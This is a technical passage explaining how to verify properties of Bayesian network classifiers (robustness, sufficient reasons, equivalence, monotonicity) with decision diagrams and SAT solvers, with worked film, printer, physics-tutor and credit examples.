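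Unateness is a weaker property than monotonicity. Each feature must have a direction in which changing it never turns a yes decision into a no, but the direction may differ between features. The program runs the same comparison in both directions for each feature. Any monotone classifier is unate, including the film classifier. So is any naive Bayes classifier with binary features, because a feature's effect on the odds doesn't depend on the other features. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to recognise Republicans from 16 votes in the US House of Representatives. Its decisions are not monotone, because a yes vote is evidence that a member is a Republican on some issues and evidence against it on others. Swapping yes and no on the issues where a yes vote is evidence against it would make the decisions monotone.

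A feature is irrelevant if changing it never changes the decision. A fully reduced diagram contains no node whose edges all lead to the same place, so a feature is irrelevant exactly when no node tests it. One pass over the nodes is enough to find every irrelevant feature. All four features appear in the film diagram, so none is irrelevant at the threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.575, the decision function would be "F and A", and G and M would be irrelevant to the decision even though they would still change the posterior.

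This check can also reveal whether a classifier uses a feature that it shouldn't. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a university admissions classifier that accepts applicants who passed the entrance exam if they also applied before, have good grades, have work experience or come from a rich hometown. For a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither good grades nor work experience, the hometown alone determines the outcome, so the classifier is biased by the paper's definition. If no node tested the hometown, that would prove that it has no direct effect, but correlated features could still act as proxies.

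### Comparing two classifiers

Two fully reduced diagrams with the same feature order are identical if and only if the classifiers they represent make the same decision on every instance. Comparing the diagrams therefore shows whether simplifying or retraining a classifier has changed any of its decisions.

Suppose someone replaces the film network with a naive Bayes classifier that has the same probability of each feature given the class. These probabilities follow from the original tables. The probability of F = 1 is 0.433 given C = 0 and 0.679 given C = 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the new decision function is "F and (A or M)". Its diagram has no node for G, so the two classifiers are not equivalent. Going through both diagrams in parallel shows that the classifiers disagree only on the instance with G = F = 1 and A = M = 0, where the posterior is 0.524 in the film network and 0.467 in naive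 Bayes.

The film network gives this instance a probability of 2.2%, so the two classifiers agree on 97.8% of films if the network is right about how often each instance occurs. Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call this measure the expected classification agreement. Their algorithm removes features that are expensive to observe, choosing which to keep and a new threshold to maximize the agreement within a budget. As with an approximate diagram, the two classifiers can still make different decisions on rare instances when agreement is high.

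### How many features must change

Decision robustness is the smallest number of features that must change before the decision on an instance x changes. Shih computes it from the bottom of the diagram up, with one calculation per node:

r(node) = min( r(child that matches x), 1 + r(other child) )

The value r is infinite at the terminal node for the current decision and 0 at the one for the opposite decision. The value of r at the top of the diagram is the robustness, and calculating it takes time proportional to N.

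The film with A = G = F = M = 0, for example, gets a no. The M node has r = 1, because changing M leads to yes. The second F node has r = 2, because both F and M have to change, and the first F node has r = 1. At the G node, leaving G at 0 gives 2, and changing it gives 1 + 1 = 2. The A node has the same two values, so the robustness is 2. Getting a yes with the fewest changes means changing F and one other feature. The other fifteen instances all have a robustness of 1, so the average is 17/16. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute such an average from a diagram without checking each instance.

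A high posterior doesn't imply a robust decision. In the naive Bayes admissions classifier from the 2018 paper by Shih and colleagues, which has a threshold of 0.5, a first-time applicant with work experience and good grades who failed the entrance exam has a posterior of 0.989. The posterior would fall to 0.255 without the good grades and to 0.293 without the work experience, so either change alone would lead to a rejection. An applicant who also passed the exam has an only slightly higher posterior, 0.997, but a robustness of 2, meaning that it would take at least two changes to reverse the decision.

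### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Every value in the set is necessary, so dropping any of them loses the guarantee. Shih and colleagues introduced these sets as "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of Boolean logic.

The film with all four features equal to 1 has three sufficient reasons, each pairing F = 1 with one of A = 1, G = 1 or M = 1. The film with all four features equal to 0 has two sufficient reasons, F = 0 and A = G = M = 0, each of which guarantees a no by itself.

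A program can find one sufficient reason by starting with the whole instance and going through the values in turn, dropping each one if the remaining values still guarantee the decision. With n features, this takes n checks of an if-then rule. The result depends on the order in which the program tries the values, so it may not be the shortest sufficient reason. In the admissions example, work experience and good grades are together sufficient for an applicant with all four points in their favour. But a program that drops work experience first must keep the other three values.

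A recursive program finds all the sufficient reasons for a decision from the diagram. When the decision is yes, it first finds the reasons that don't mention the top feature, which are those that guarantee a yes in both of that feature's subgraphs. It then adds the reasons that need the instance's value of that feature. A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. In the classifier for congressional votes, one Republican's record had 30, and the two shortest had nine votes each. No decision by this classifier has a sufficient reason of fewer than nine votes. Nine votes are a rather long explanation, but they guarantee the same decision for all 128 combinations of the other seven.

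Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason for the decision. Changing only that value changes the decision. In the film classifier, F = 1 is necessary for every yes, so every positive instance has a robustness of 1. Changing several necessary values at once may leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a classifier outputs yes exactly when Z = 1 and X = Y. If all three features are 1, each value is necessary, but changing both X and Y still gives a yes, with a different sufficient reason.

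If features have more than two values, a reason that uses only the instance's own values can be too narrow. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that divides age and body mass index into ranges. For a patient aged 42 with an index of 28, the only such reason is "at least 40 years old, with an index from 27 to below 30". Allowing sets of values gives two broader conditions, either of which guarantees the same decision: an age of at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with an index of at least 25. For circuits of the kind that Zhang and Darwiche's compiler produces, a program can compute in linear time a formula that covers all of these broader reasons.

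### A printer and a physics tutor

Several of these checks, including the one for robustness, come from *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih et al., 2019). The paper includes case studies on two networks, which Shih also describes in his thesis.

One of the classifiers in win95pts, the network for printer faults, uses 16 binary features to determine whether the printer is offline. In the case study, it classifies an instance with seven features equal to 1 as "offline". The shortest sufficient reason for this answer is that the printer icon is greyed out, the problem is repeatable, and the graphics are not distorted. These three observations guarantee the same answer for all 8,192 combinations of the other thirteen features.

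None of the rule's three conditions can be dropped, so the classifier must classify as online at least one instance with a greyed-out icon and a repeatable problem, and the graphics in that instance must be distorted. This makes sense, since a printer that produces distorted graphics is presumably connected. A technician can check a rule this short against their experience, which would be much harder with the network's 76 probability tables.

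Shih also computed a weaker explanation for the same instance, the smallest set of features that must stay at 1 to keep the answer when all the others are 0. This set contains only the greyed-out icon. The answer would therefore still have been "offline" if the other six features had been 0 instead of 1, but the icon doesn't guarantee that answer for every combination of their values.

The 2018 paper by Shih and colleagues proves that the two kinds of explanation coincide for monotone classifiers. The second case study examines such a classifier, which the Andes physics tutor uses to assess whether a student has learned to solve kinematics problems. Checking its diagram proved that it is monotone. For a student with a positive assessment and five of the 24 features equal to 1, three features were responsible: the student had tried kinematics for acceleration, for duration and for displacement.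 Because the classifier is monotone, these three guarantee a positive assessment whatever the values of the other 21.

The same student's assessment has a robustness of only 1, so changing a single feature from 1 to 0 makes it negative. That feature must be one of the three, because changing the others cannot make the assessment negative. Monotonicity rules out one kind of unreasonable behaviour, but a single wrong observation can still reverse a student's result.

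### Naive Bayes without a diagram

For naive Bayes classifiers, some of these questions don't require compilation, because the classifiers are linear threshold functions. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) traces this result to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) uses this property to find a shortest sufficient reason by sorting the features.

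The example classifier labels a radio listener as young or old based on which of four stations they like. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, the odds of being young are 12.6, and the label is "young" if the odds are above 1. Changing the listener's answer for station 1 would divide the odds by 614, for station 2 by 361, and for station 4 by 12. The answer for station 3 is already the one less favourable to "young", so changing it can't lower the odds.

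The algorithm keeps the features with the largest factors until the rest are too weak to change the decision. If stations 3 and 4 vary freely, the odds can fall only to 12.6 / 12 = 1.05, which is still above 1. If station 2 also varies, the odds can fall far below 1. Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 is therefore a shortest sufficient reason. Sorting n features by factor takes time on the order of n log n.

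The same factors can be used to calculate the decision's robustness, which is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it. Changing the features with the largest factors first reaches the threshold in the fewest steps. For this listener, changing station 1 is enough. An if-then rule is just as simple to check. The program fixes the features in the condition, sets every other feature to its least favourable value and tests whether the required answer still results.

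But sorting does not help with every question. The earlier proof that compilation is NP-hard used a classifier whose features add or subtract whole numbers. If we give it one more feature that adds or subtracts 1/2, that feature can change the decision only when the others sum to exactly zero. Deciding whether the new feature is irrelevant is therefore as hard as number partitioning, and so is deciding whether the classifiers with and without it are equivalent.

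Marques-Silva and colleagues criticise the compilation approach for needing exponential time and space in the worst case, and their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 data sets. A compiler based on the work of Shih and colleagues finished only nine of the classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The direct method took at most twelve seconds to list all the sufficient reasons for an instance, or the first million if there were more. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the compiler, because it accepted only binary features and each many-valued feature had to be split into several binary ones.

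Compilation is done only once, and Shih describes it as a trade-off in which a first step that may need a lot of computation makes many later questions quick to answer. In the experiment, compilation took between one second and 72 minutes for the nine successful cases. Averaged over all the instances in each data set, this was between a fraction of a second and about 50 seconds per instance. Even without the compilation time, listing the reasons from the diagram was 4 to 20 times slower than the direct method.

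The direct method is better if the only goal is to explain a naive Bayes classifier's decisions. Compilation is useful for networks with hidden variables, where the features' effects don't simply add up, and for tasks such as checking equivalence or irrelevance and counting counterexamples.

### Instances that cannot occur

The checks so far cover every combination of feature values, including some that may be impossible. For example, a medical record should not describe a patient as both male and pregnant, and it may be acceptable for a property to fail only on such records. A domain constraint is a formula that is true for exactly the possible instances.

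To take a constraint into account in an if-then rule, the program adds it to the rule's condition. Suppose that every film with G = 1 also has F = 1. This excludes four of the sixteen instances, among them both counterexamples to the rule "if A = 1 and G = 1, the answer is yes", so the rule now holds. Other results change too:

| Question | All 16 instances | The 12 possible instances |
|---|---|---|
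| Do A = 1 and G = 1 guarantee a yes? | No, there are two counterexamples | Yes |
| What is the robustness of A = G = F = M = 1? | 1 (change F) | 2 (change F and G) |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason for its yes? | F = 1 and one other value | G = 1 |

For robustness, the program measures the distance to the nearest instance that is possible and has the opposite decision. It can use the same recursion on a diagram that combines the constraint with the decision function. In the worst case, the size of this diagram is the product of the sizes of the two original diagrams.

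Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the decision function f as undefined on impossible instances. They show that the sufficient reasons for a yes are then those of the formula "if the constraint holds, then f". This formula counts every impossible instance as a yes, and existing algorithms can process it without modification. Counting impossible instances as no can make the reasons longer, because each reason then has to rule them out as well. In the film example, G = 1 would no longer be enough without F = 1. Gorji and Rubin also prove that for every sufficient reason found without the constraint, there is one found with it that is the same or more general.

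To check monotonicity, a program has to compare all pairs of possible instances in which every feature that equals 1 in the first also equals 1 in the second. If it only compares instances that differ in one feature, it can miss violations. Suppose a classifier has only two features, X and Y, which are always equal, and it answers yes if both are 0 and no if both are 1. Its decisions are not monotone, but no two possible instances differ in just one feature, so the program would find no violation.

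A constraint can also make a rule trivially true by excluding every instance that meets the rule's condition. Counting the instances that meet the condition and are allowed by the constraint reveals this problem. In the film example, two instances with A = G = 1 remain, so the rule is not trivially true.

A false constraint is more dangerous. Gorji and Rubin assume that excluded instances never appear in the data, but a typing error or a faulty sensor can produce a combination that is impossible in reality, and the proof does not cover the classifier's answer to it. A zero in the network's probability tables is not good evidence that a combination is impossible, because the training data may simply have contained no such case. A system that relies on a constraint should therefore check every input against it before classification and send any input that violates it to a human.

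## Checking rules and monotonicity with a SAT solver

Each check on a decision diagram needs its own algorithm, and adding a domain constraint can make the diagram much larger. Stepka and colleagues instead use one general-purpose program for every property, a SAT solver. Given a Boolean formula, a SAT solver either finds values for the variables that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Stepka and colleagues began this work as a summer project in 2023 and published it the following year. Their method has four steps:

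1. Compile the network and its threshold into an ordered decision diagram with the 2019 compiler by Shih and colleagues.
2. Translate the diagram's nodes and edges into a Boolean formula.
3. Add the negation of the property, which says that some instance violates it.
4. Run the solver. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no instance violates the property, which proves it. The answer "satisfiable" comes with values for the features, and these are a counterexample.

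### The film classifier as a formula

Solvers take a formula in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause is one or more simple statements joined by "or". For example, "if p and q, then r" can be written as the clause "not p, or not q, or r".

The film classifier's diagram for the order A, G, F, M has five inner nodes, here called a, g, f₁, f₂ and m after the features they test, and the two ends, yes and no. Each of the seven gets a variable that is true if the instance's path goes through it. Each edge then becomes one clause:

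| Node | Clause for the value 1 | Clause for the value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | if a and A = 1, then f₁ | if a and A = 0, then g |
| g | if g and G = 1, then f₁ | if g and G = 0, then f₂ |
| f₁ | if f₁ and F = 1, then yes | if f₁ and F = 0, then no |
| f₂ | if f₂ and F = 1, then m | if f₂ and F = 0, then no |
| m | if m and M = 1, then yes | if m and M = 0, then no |

An eleventh clause says that a is true, because every path starts there. To check the rule "if F = 0, the answer is no", we add its negation: F = 0, yes is true and no is false. The solver now looks for clauses in which only one statement can still be true, and makes that statement true. This is called unit propagation, and here it is enough to settle the question:

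- Since F = 0 and no is false, f₁ and f₂ must both be false.
- Since a is true and f₁ is false, A must be 0, which makes g true.
- Since g is true and f₁ is false, G must be 0, which makes f₂ true.

But f₂ is already false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. These steps prove the rule for all eight instances with F = 0. In harder problems, propagation stops before it reaches an answer. The solver then guesses a value and continues. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and adds a clause that prevents the same mistake.

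The rule "if A = 1 and G = 1, the answer is yes" is false. To check it, we add its negation to the formula, which sets A = 1 and G = 1 and makes yes false and no true. Propagation makes f₁ true and then sets F = 0, leaving M unrestricted. The solver might return the instance with A = G = 1 and F = M = 0. To find another counterexample, we add the clause "A = 0, or G = 0, or F = 1, or M = 1", which excludes only that instance, and run the solver again. It returns the same instance with M = 1. Excluding that one too makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the list of counterexamples is complete. Since M makes no difference here, the shorter clause "A = 0, or G = 0, or F = 1" would have excluded both at once. Shorter clauses like this matter for larger classifiers, where a false rule can have millions of counterexamples.

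The eleven clauses are enough for correct answers, but Stepka and colleagues use a larger encoding that helps the solver reach them sooner. It has a variable for every edge as well as every node, and one for every value of every feature. A node or edge is active if the instance's path uses it. The clauses express the following conditions:

- An active node has an active outgoing edge and, unless it is the starting node, an active incoming edge.
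- An active edge connects two active nodes, and its feature has the value on the edge.
- If a node is active, so is its edge for the value that the feature has.
- For the value that each feature has, some edge with that value is active.
- Exactly one node at each level of the diagram is active.

The last condition works only if every path visits every level. The film diagram would need three extra nodes for this, because some of its paths skip G or M. With this condition, every instance corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula, and unit propagation alone finds everything that follows from fixing or excluding values. The encoding doesn't fix the values of the two ends, so each query sets one to true and the other to false.

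### The two queries

Stepka and colleagues define one query for if-then rules and one for monotonicity. The conditions of an if-then rule can be ranges, such as "income is at least medium". The program turns each condition into a clause that lists the permitted values, such as "income is medium, or income is high", and then adds the requirement that the classifier's output contradict the rule.

The monotonicity query concerns one feature, such as a loan applicant's credit score. As the score rises and everything else stays the same, the decision should change at most once. A bank would struggle to defend a classifier that rejects applicants with low and high scores but accepts those in between. The user can fix some of the other features, for instance to check only applicants without debt.

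This property compares three instances, so the formula contains three copies of the classifier. The feature's value must increase from the first copy to the second and from the second to the third. The program encodes this ordering by listing all the permitted pairs of values. It then runs the solver twice, first looking for the answers no, yes, no and then for yes, no, yes. The property holds if the formula is unsatisfiable in both runs.

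Three copies are enough however many values the feature has, because a decision that changes more than once must show one of these patterns at three of those values. The three values need not be consecutive, although the paper describes them that way. If the answers for four values are "no, yes, yes, no", the first, second and fourth show a pattern, but no three consecutive answers do. The algorithm handles this correctly because it only requires the values to increase.

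The query is weaker than a check for monotone decisions in two ways. First, it accepts either direction, and the direction can differ between instances, so a classifier passes even if more assets turn a no into a yes for some applicants and a yes into a no for others. Second, a feature with only two values always passes, because a violation requires three increasing values. Every feature of the film classifier is binary, so this query could never find a fault in it. A stricter query needs only two copies. It requires the feature to be lower in the first copy, all other features to be equal, and the answer to be yes in the first copy and no in the second. Any solution is an instance for which raising the feature changes a yes to a no.

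### Mistakes in the printed definition and algorithm

The paper formally defines a classifier as monotonic in a feature if its decision function is both positive monotonic (the answer never falls as the feature rises) and negative monotonic (the answer never rises). Both hold only if the answer never changes with the feature, which would make the feature irrelevant. The rest of the paper, including its statement that the answer may flip once, makes clear that "both" should be "either". The algorithm uses the intended meaning, so the error doesn't affect the results.

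The algorithm has a more serious gap. As printed, it adds the three copies, the features that the user has fixed, the increasing order and the pattern of answers, but it doesn't require the remaining features to be equal across the copies. Unless the user has fixed every feature except the one being checked, the three copies may describe different applicants.

Suppose a classifier ignores X, which has the values 0, 1 and 2, and answers yes exactly when Z = 1. It is monotonic in X. But if Z can differ between the three copies, the solver finds a low-high-low pattern with X = 0 and Z = 0 in the first copy, X = 1 and Z = 1 in the second, and X = 2 and Z = 0 in the third. The changes in the answer come from Z, so this is not a real counterexample.

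A proof of monotonicity is valid even with the constraint missing. Removing a constraint from a formula can add solutions but never remove any, so a formula that is unsatisfiable without the constraint is also unsatisfiable with it. A counterexample may be false, however, so the user has to check whether the three instances differ only in the feature of interest. Using the same variables for all the other features in all three copies avoids this problem, because those features are then automatically equal. Stepka and colleagues released their code, which may already contain such a constraint. The classifier that ignores X is a quick test for any implementation, since a correct program must report that this classifier is monotonic.

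An error that adds a constraint is more dangerous, because it can produce false proofs. The paper's table of clauses contains an example. The logical column correctly gives the condition that *some* edge with the feature's value is active, but the finished clause includes only one edge. Applying this clause to every node would make all the nodes at a level active at once, which contradicts the condition that only one is active. If any level had more than one node, every formula would be unsatisfiable and the program would "prove" every property. The code evidently doesn't do this, because 93 of the 110 rule checks in the paper's credit study found counterexamples.

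### Running times

Stepka and colleagues tested the method on five networks from the literature, using the solver MiniSat on a single processor. For each network they generated twenty random queries, ten of each type, and averaged the times over ten runs.

| | admission | asia | child | alarm | win95pts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in the network | 3 | 8 | 20 | 37 | 76 |
| Levels in the diagram | 3 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 17 |
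| Nodes in the diagram | 3 | 3 | 41 | 142 | 260 |
| Clauses | 50 | 50 | 1,236 | 4,316 | 6,257 |
| Compilation (seconds) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 220 | 280 |
| Encoding (seconds) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0036 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Average query (seconds) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Translating the diagram into clauses takes almost no time. Compiling win95pts, the printer network, takes about as long as 80 queries but only has to be done once. A bank or hospital with a few dozen rules could therefore check them all within minutes and repeat the checks whenever a rule changed.

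These results are weak evidence of how the method performs on larger classifiers. The diagrams for admission and asia have only three nodes, so their timings mainly reflect the program's fixed overhead. The win95pts classifier has 16 binary features, so it has 65,536 instances. A program that calculated about 234 posteriors a second would cover them all in the 280 seconds that compilation took, and could then check any rule against the resulting table. The method becomes worthwhile when there are too many instances to list, and compilation is then the limiting step. For the physics tutor Andes, it took hours.

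The average query times are also hard to interpret because they combine the two types of query. The features of win95pts are binary, so its monotonicity queries can't have counterexamples and a solver can reject them almost immediately. This may explain why queries took longer for alarm, which has a smaller formula but includes features with three or four values.

### Ten credit classifiers

In the paper's case study, a hypothetical bank must show a regulator that its classifier follows certain rules before using it. This is the study of ten credit networks and eleven expert rules mentioned in the first section. Stepka and colleagues trained all the networks on the same 7,000 records, with eleven features such as income, age and payment history. They learned each network's graph from a different random sample of 700 of these records and randomly chose the method for estimating its probabilities.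 Besides the rules, they checked one monotonicity query on every network, about the effect of assets for debt-free applicants with a high net worth, steady employment in a medium-income profession, and a very good payment record.

| Network | Rules satisfied | Accuracy on 3,000 test cases | Monotonicity query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN4 | 7 (64%) | 72.30% | counterexample |
| BN9 | 4 (36%) | 68.10% | proved |
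| BN7 | 3 (27%) | 72.27% | counterexample |
| BN5 | 2 (18%) | 72.33% | counterexample |
| BN1 | 1 (9%) | 72.43% | proved |
| BN8 | 0 | 72.40% | proved |
| BN6 | 0 | 72.37% | proved |
| BN0 | 0 | 70.03% | proved |
| BN2 | 0 | 70.03% | proved |
| BN3 | 0 | 68.10% | proved |

The solver proved that BN4 satisfies the first rule, so no applicant who meets that rule's conditions can get a negative rating. The first rule that BN4 violated was number 4 (counting from 0). The paper gives two counterexamples, one for each age group the rule covers. Both are applicants without debt whom the rule requires the classifier to accept. Some of their other features make no difference to the result, so each counterexample represents a group of applicants. A credit expert could look at such a group and decide whether the network or the rule is wrong.

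Test accuracy was a poor guide to compliance. BN3 and BN9 have the same accuracy, but BN3 satisfies none of the eleven rules and BN9 satisfies four. A bank choosing a classifier by accuracy alone would have picked BN1, which violates ten.

Stepka and colleagues conclude that following the rules doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. BN4 is enough to support this for these data, since it satisfies the most rules and has nearly the highest accuracy. But ten networks are too few to establish a general relationship. The correlation between rules satisfied and accuracy is 0.12, and by a standard approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.70. The networks also came from the same records, and none was trained to follow the rules, so the study can't show how forcing a network to comply would affect its accuracy.

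The compliance score is a rough measure because the rules overlap. As printed, rules 4 and 10 are identical. Rules 1 and 9 follow from rules 0 and 2, since every applicant they cover falls under one of those two, depending on the applicant's assets. This leaves eight separate rules, and BN4 satisfies five of them. A solver can detect such redundancy without a classifier, by searching for an applicant who meets the conditions of rule 1 but not those of rule 0 or rule 2, and finding none.

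All eleven rules also require a positive rating. A classifier that accepted everyone would satisfy all of them and pass the monotonicity query. BN4 may lead partly because it accepts more applicants in the groups that the rules describe. A better set of rules would also specify who must be rejected.

BN4 is one of the three networks that failed the monotonicity query, while all five networks that satisfied no rules passed it. The three failures need checking because the query did not fix the values of five features besides assets. If these features could differ between the copies, the solver may have compared a poor applicant who has a good income to an average applicant who has a bad income. The seven proofs of monotonicity hold whether or not the features could differ.

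### What the formula adds to the diagram

For a single if-then rule, the solver has no advantage in principle. The search through the diagram described earlier already answers the if-then query that Stepka and colleagues present as new, and unit propagation on their encoding does much the same work as that search. Diagrams are also still better for counting counterexamples.

The formula is more useful when a property involves more than one classifier or other conditions. A domain constraint can be added as a few clauses, without building a combined diagram. Two classifiers can be compared even if their diagrams test the features in different orders, because the two sets of clauses can share the feature variables. The solver then looks for an instance on which one classifier outputs yes and the other no. This search takes exponential time in the worst case, but it avoids recompiling either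 classifier in the other's order.

Stepka and colleagues emphasise that the classifier can be part of a larger system. Suppose a bank approves a loan automatically if the classifier accepts the applicant and the amount is below a limit, and otherwise sends the application to an employee. These conditions are easy to write as clauses, and the solver can then check a property of the whole procedure, such as "no applicant with a poor payment history gets a large loan automatically". This property may hold even if the classifier itself accepts some of these applicants. Many solvers can also output a proof of an "unsatisfiable" answer for a separate program to check. Yang, Tan and colleagues have worked on certifying solver results for neural networks with binary weights.

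Stepka and colleagues named two extensions as future work, the first of which was to handle more than two classes. Their if-then query needs little change, since its negation only has to allow any class other than the required one. They lacked a suitable compiler, but Zhang and Darwiche's compiler now produces a circuit for each class, and a standard translation can turn such circuits into clauses. The monotonicity query would also need classes with a natural order, such as low, medium and high risk.

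The second extension was to retrain a network using its counterexamples. The simplest way would be to add each counterexample to the training data with the answer the rule requires. But changing a probability table to correct one decision can alter many others, so a developer would have to recompile the network and check every rule again after each round of retraining. The added records would also describe applicants the bank never observed, and enough of them would move the network's probabilities away from the frequencies in the real data.

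## Proving statements about the probabilities themselves

A decision diagram records only which side of the threshold each posterior falls on, so the films with posteriors of 0.524 and 0.673 both end at "yes". Proving statements about the posterior itself requires more than one diagram or a different method.

### Confidence bands from repeated compilation

One way to get such proofs is to compile the same network into several diagrams, each with a different threshold. A yes at threshold T means the posterior is at least T, and a no means it is below T, so each diagram gives one bound on the posterior of every instance.

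For the film classifier, the functions are easiest to derive from the odds. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a threshold of 0.7 to odds of 2.33. No instance with F = 0 has odds above 0.94. With F = 1, the odds are:

| G | M | Odds if A = 0 | Odds if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.32 | 2.06 |

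At a threshold of 0.6, no instance with A = 0 qualifies. With A = 1, every instance qualifies except the one with G = M = 0, so the decision function is "A and F and (G or M)". At 0.7, no instance qualifies because the highest odds are 2.06, so the diagram is a single "no" node. This proves that the posterior is below 0.7 for every film.

Combining these diagrams with the one for 0.5 gives four bands:

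| Posterior | Instances in the band | Number | Share of films, according to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 to below 0.7 | A = F = 1, and G or M is 1 | 3 | 34% |
| 0.5 to below 0.6 | F = 1, and either A = 1 with G = M = 0, or A = 0 with G or M equal to 1 | 4 | 20% |
| below 0.5 | F = 0, or A = G = M = 0 | 9 | 46% |

All the checks on decision diagrams now apply to the posterior too. For example, a program can use the diagram for 0.6 to verify the if-then rule that every film with A = F = M = 1 has a posterior of at least 0.6. With the diagrams for 0.5 and 0.6, it can also check whether changing one feature ever moves a film from below 0.5 to 0.6 or more. This does happen, since changing F from 0 to 1 raises the posterior of a film with A = G = M = 1 from 0.483 to 0.673.

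Finer bands require more compilations. To find the highest posterior to within 0.001, a program can halve the range of possible values ten times, compiling once at each step. Recovering every posterior exactly would usually take far too many compilations, because the decision function changes whenever the threshold passes an instance's posterior. The film classifier's 16 instances all have different posteriors, so it has 17 decision functions, including "always yes" and "always no".

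A compiler with a fixed threshold of 0.5 can still produce the bands if the user changes the prior. Multiplying the prior odds by (1 − T) / T has the same effect on the decisions as moving the threshold from 0.5 to T. For T = 0.6, the prior in the film network would change from 0.5 to 0.4. Compilation time depends on the network. Zhang and Darwiche's compiler took 32 minutes for the slowest of the four Andes problems, so compiling that problem at nine thresholds would take almost five hours if each took as long.

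### Monotone posteriors

Bands give no information about how the posterior moves within a band. A bank might want to guarantee that a better payment record never lowers an applicant's probability of being creditworthy, even if the decision stays the same. This property is monotonicity of the posterior, which van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2012), in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, distinguish from monotonicity of the most likely class. (They first presented the work in 2004.)

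With two classes, a monotone posterior implies monotone decisions, but the reverse is false. Suppose that raising a feature lowers the posterior from 0.4 to 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer is no both times, so the decision doesn't reveal the fall. At a threshold of 0.3, the answer would change from yes to no. In general, the posterior is monotone exactly when the decisions are monotone at every threshold. Checking the diagrams for a few thresholds catches any fall that crosses one of them, but misses falls between them. For the film classifier, the table of posteriors shows that the posterior is monotone. It contains 32 pairs of instances that differ in one feature, and in each pair the instance with the higher value has the higher posterior.

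With more than two ordered classes, van der Gaag and colleagues call a network isotone in distribution if raising the features never increases P(C ≤ c | x), the probability of class c or lower, for any c. This no longer guarantees that the most likely class is monotone. In their example, raising the features changes the probabilities of three classes, listed from lowest to highest, from 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. This meets the definition, because the probability of the lowest class falls and that of the lowest two together falls from 0.60 to 0.55, but the most likely class drops from the third to the second.

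Proving monotonicity from the network is very hard in the worst case. The problem is complete for the complexity class coNP^PP. A program has to rule out a violation among exponentially many pairs of instances, and checking even one pair requires probability calculations that can take exponential time. The problem is still coNP-complete for polytrees, which have at most one path between any two variables.

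The hardness proof starts from an arbitrary network and a question already known to be hard, whether any instance x makes P(E = 1 | x) greater than some number p. Van der Gaag and colleagues add three binary variables:

- D is a child of E. It is certain to be 1 if E = 1, and is 1 with probability (½ − p) / (1 − p) if E = 0.
- B is a new feature without parents.
- The class C is 1 exactly when D = 1 and B = 0.

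When B = 0, the posterior of C equals P(D = 1 | x), which is above ½ exactly when P(E = 1 | x) is above p. For example, if p = 0.3, the probability that D = 1 is 2/7 when E = 0, so P(E = 1 | x) = 0.3 gives a posterior of 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. When B = 1, the posterior is 0. Raising B therefore changes a yes to a no for some instance exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. The construction requires p to be at most ½, because otherwise the table entry for D would be negative.

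The paper states that the same complexity result follows directly for monotonicity of the posterior. But this network doesn't prove it, because raising B lowers any positive posterior to zero, regardless of the answer to the original question.

### Checking monotonicity from signs

Van der Gaag and colleagues also offer a fast method that may be inconclusive. It gives each arrow in the network a sign, which is positive if a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely for every combination of the other parents' values, negative if it makes them less likely, and "?" if the direction varies. Signs multiply along a path, so two negative arrows make a positive path. Parallel paths with the same sign keep that sign, while a positive and a negative path combine to "?". If the overall sign from a feature to the class is positive and no other feature is known, raising that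 feature never lowers the posterior.

A "?" doesn't prove a violation. In one small network in the paper, a feature's effect depends on a hidden variable. Bounding that variable's probability shows that the posterior lies between 0.67 and 0.69 if the feature is present and between 0.47 and 0.57 if it is absent, so the effect is positive. An existing algorithm computes such bounds and tightens them the longer it runs.

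The paper extends the guarantee to several features at once, but the extension fails for some networks. Suppose the class C has a prior of 0.5, and a hidden variable H is 1 with probability 0.5 if C = 0 and 0.6 if C = 1. Feature X copies H. Feature Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if C or H is 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. All the signs are positive, but if Y = 1, raising X from 0 to 1 lowers the posterior probability that C = 1 from 0.878 to 0.545, because H = 1 is enough to explain Y = 1 without C = 1.

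This effect, called explaining away, can't occur in a tree-shaped network of binary variables, where each variable has at most one parent, so the signs are enough to prove that the posterior is monotone there. In the film network, all the signs are positive too, but F has two parents, so the proof requires comparing the 32 pairs.

The method still helped find faults in a network for staging oesophageal cancer, built with help from specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The network had determined the correct stage for about 85% of 156 patients. Medical knowledge suggested that its output should be monotone in 21 of its 23 test results. The signs confirmed this for 19 and were inconclusive for the other two. Closer examination showed that monotonicity failed for those two, which explained why the network often gave the wrong stage for a particular group of patients.

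### BayesL

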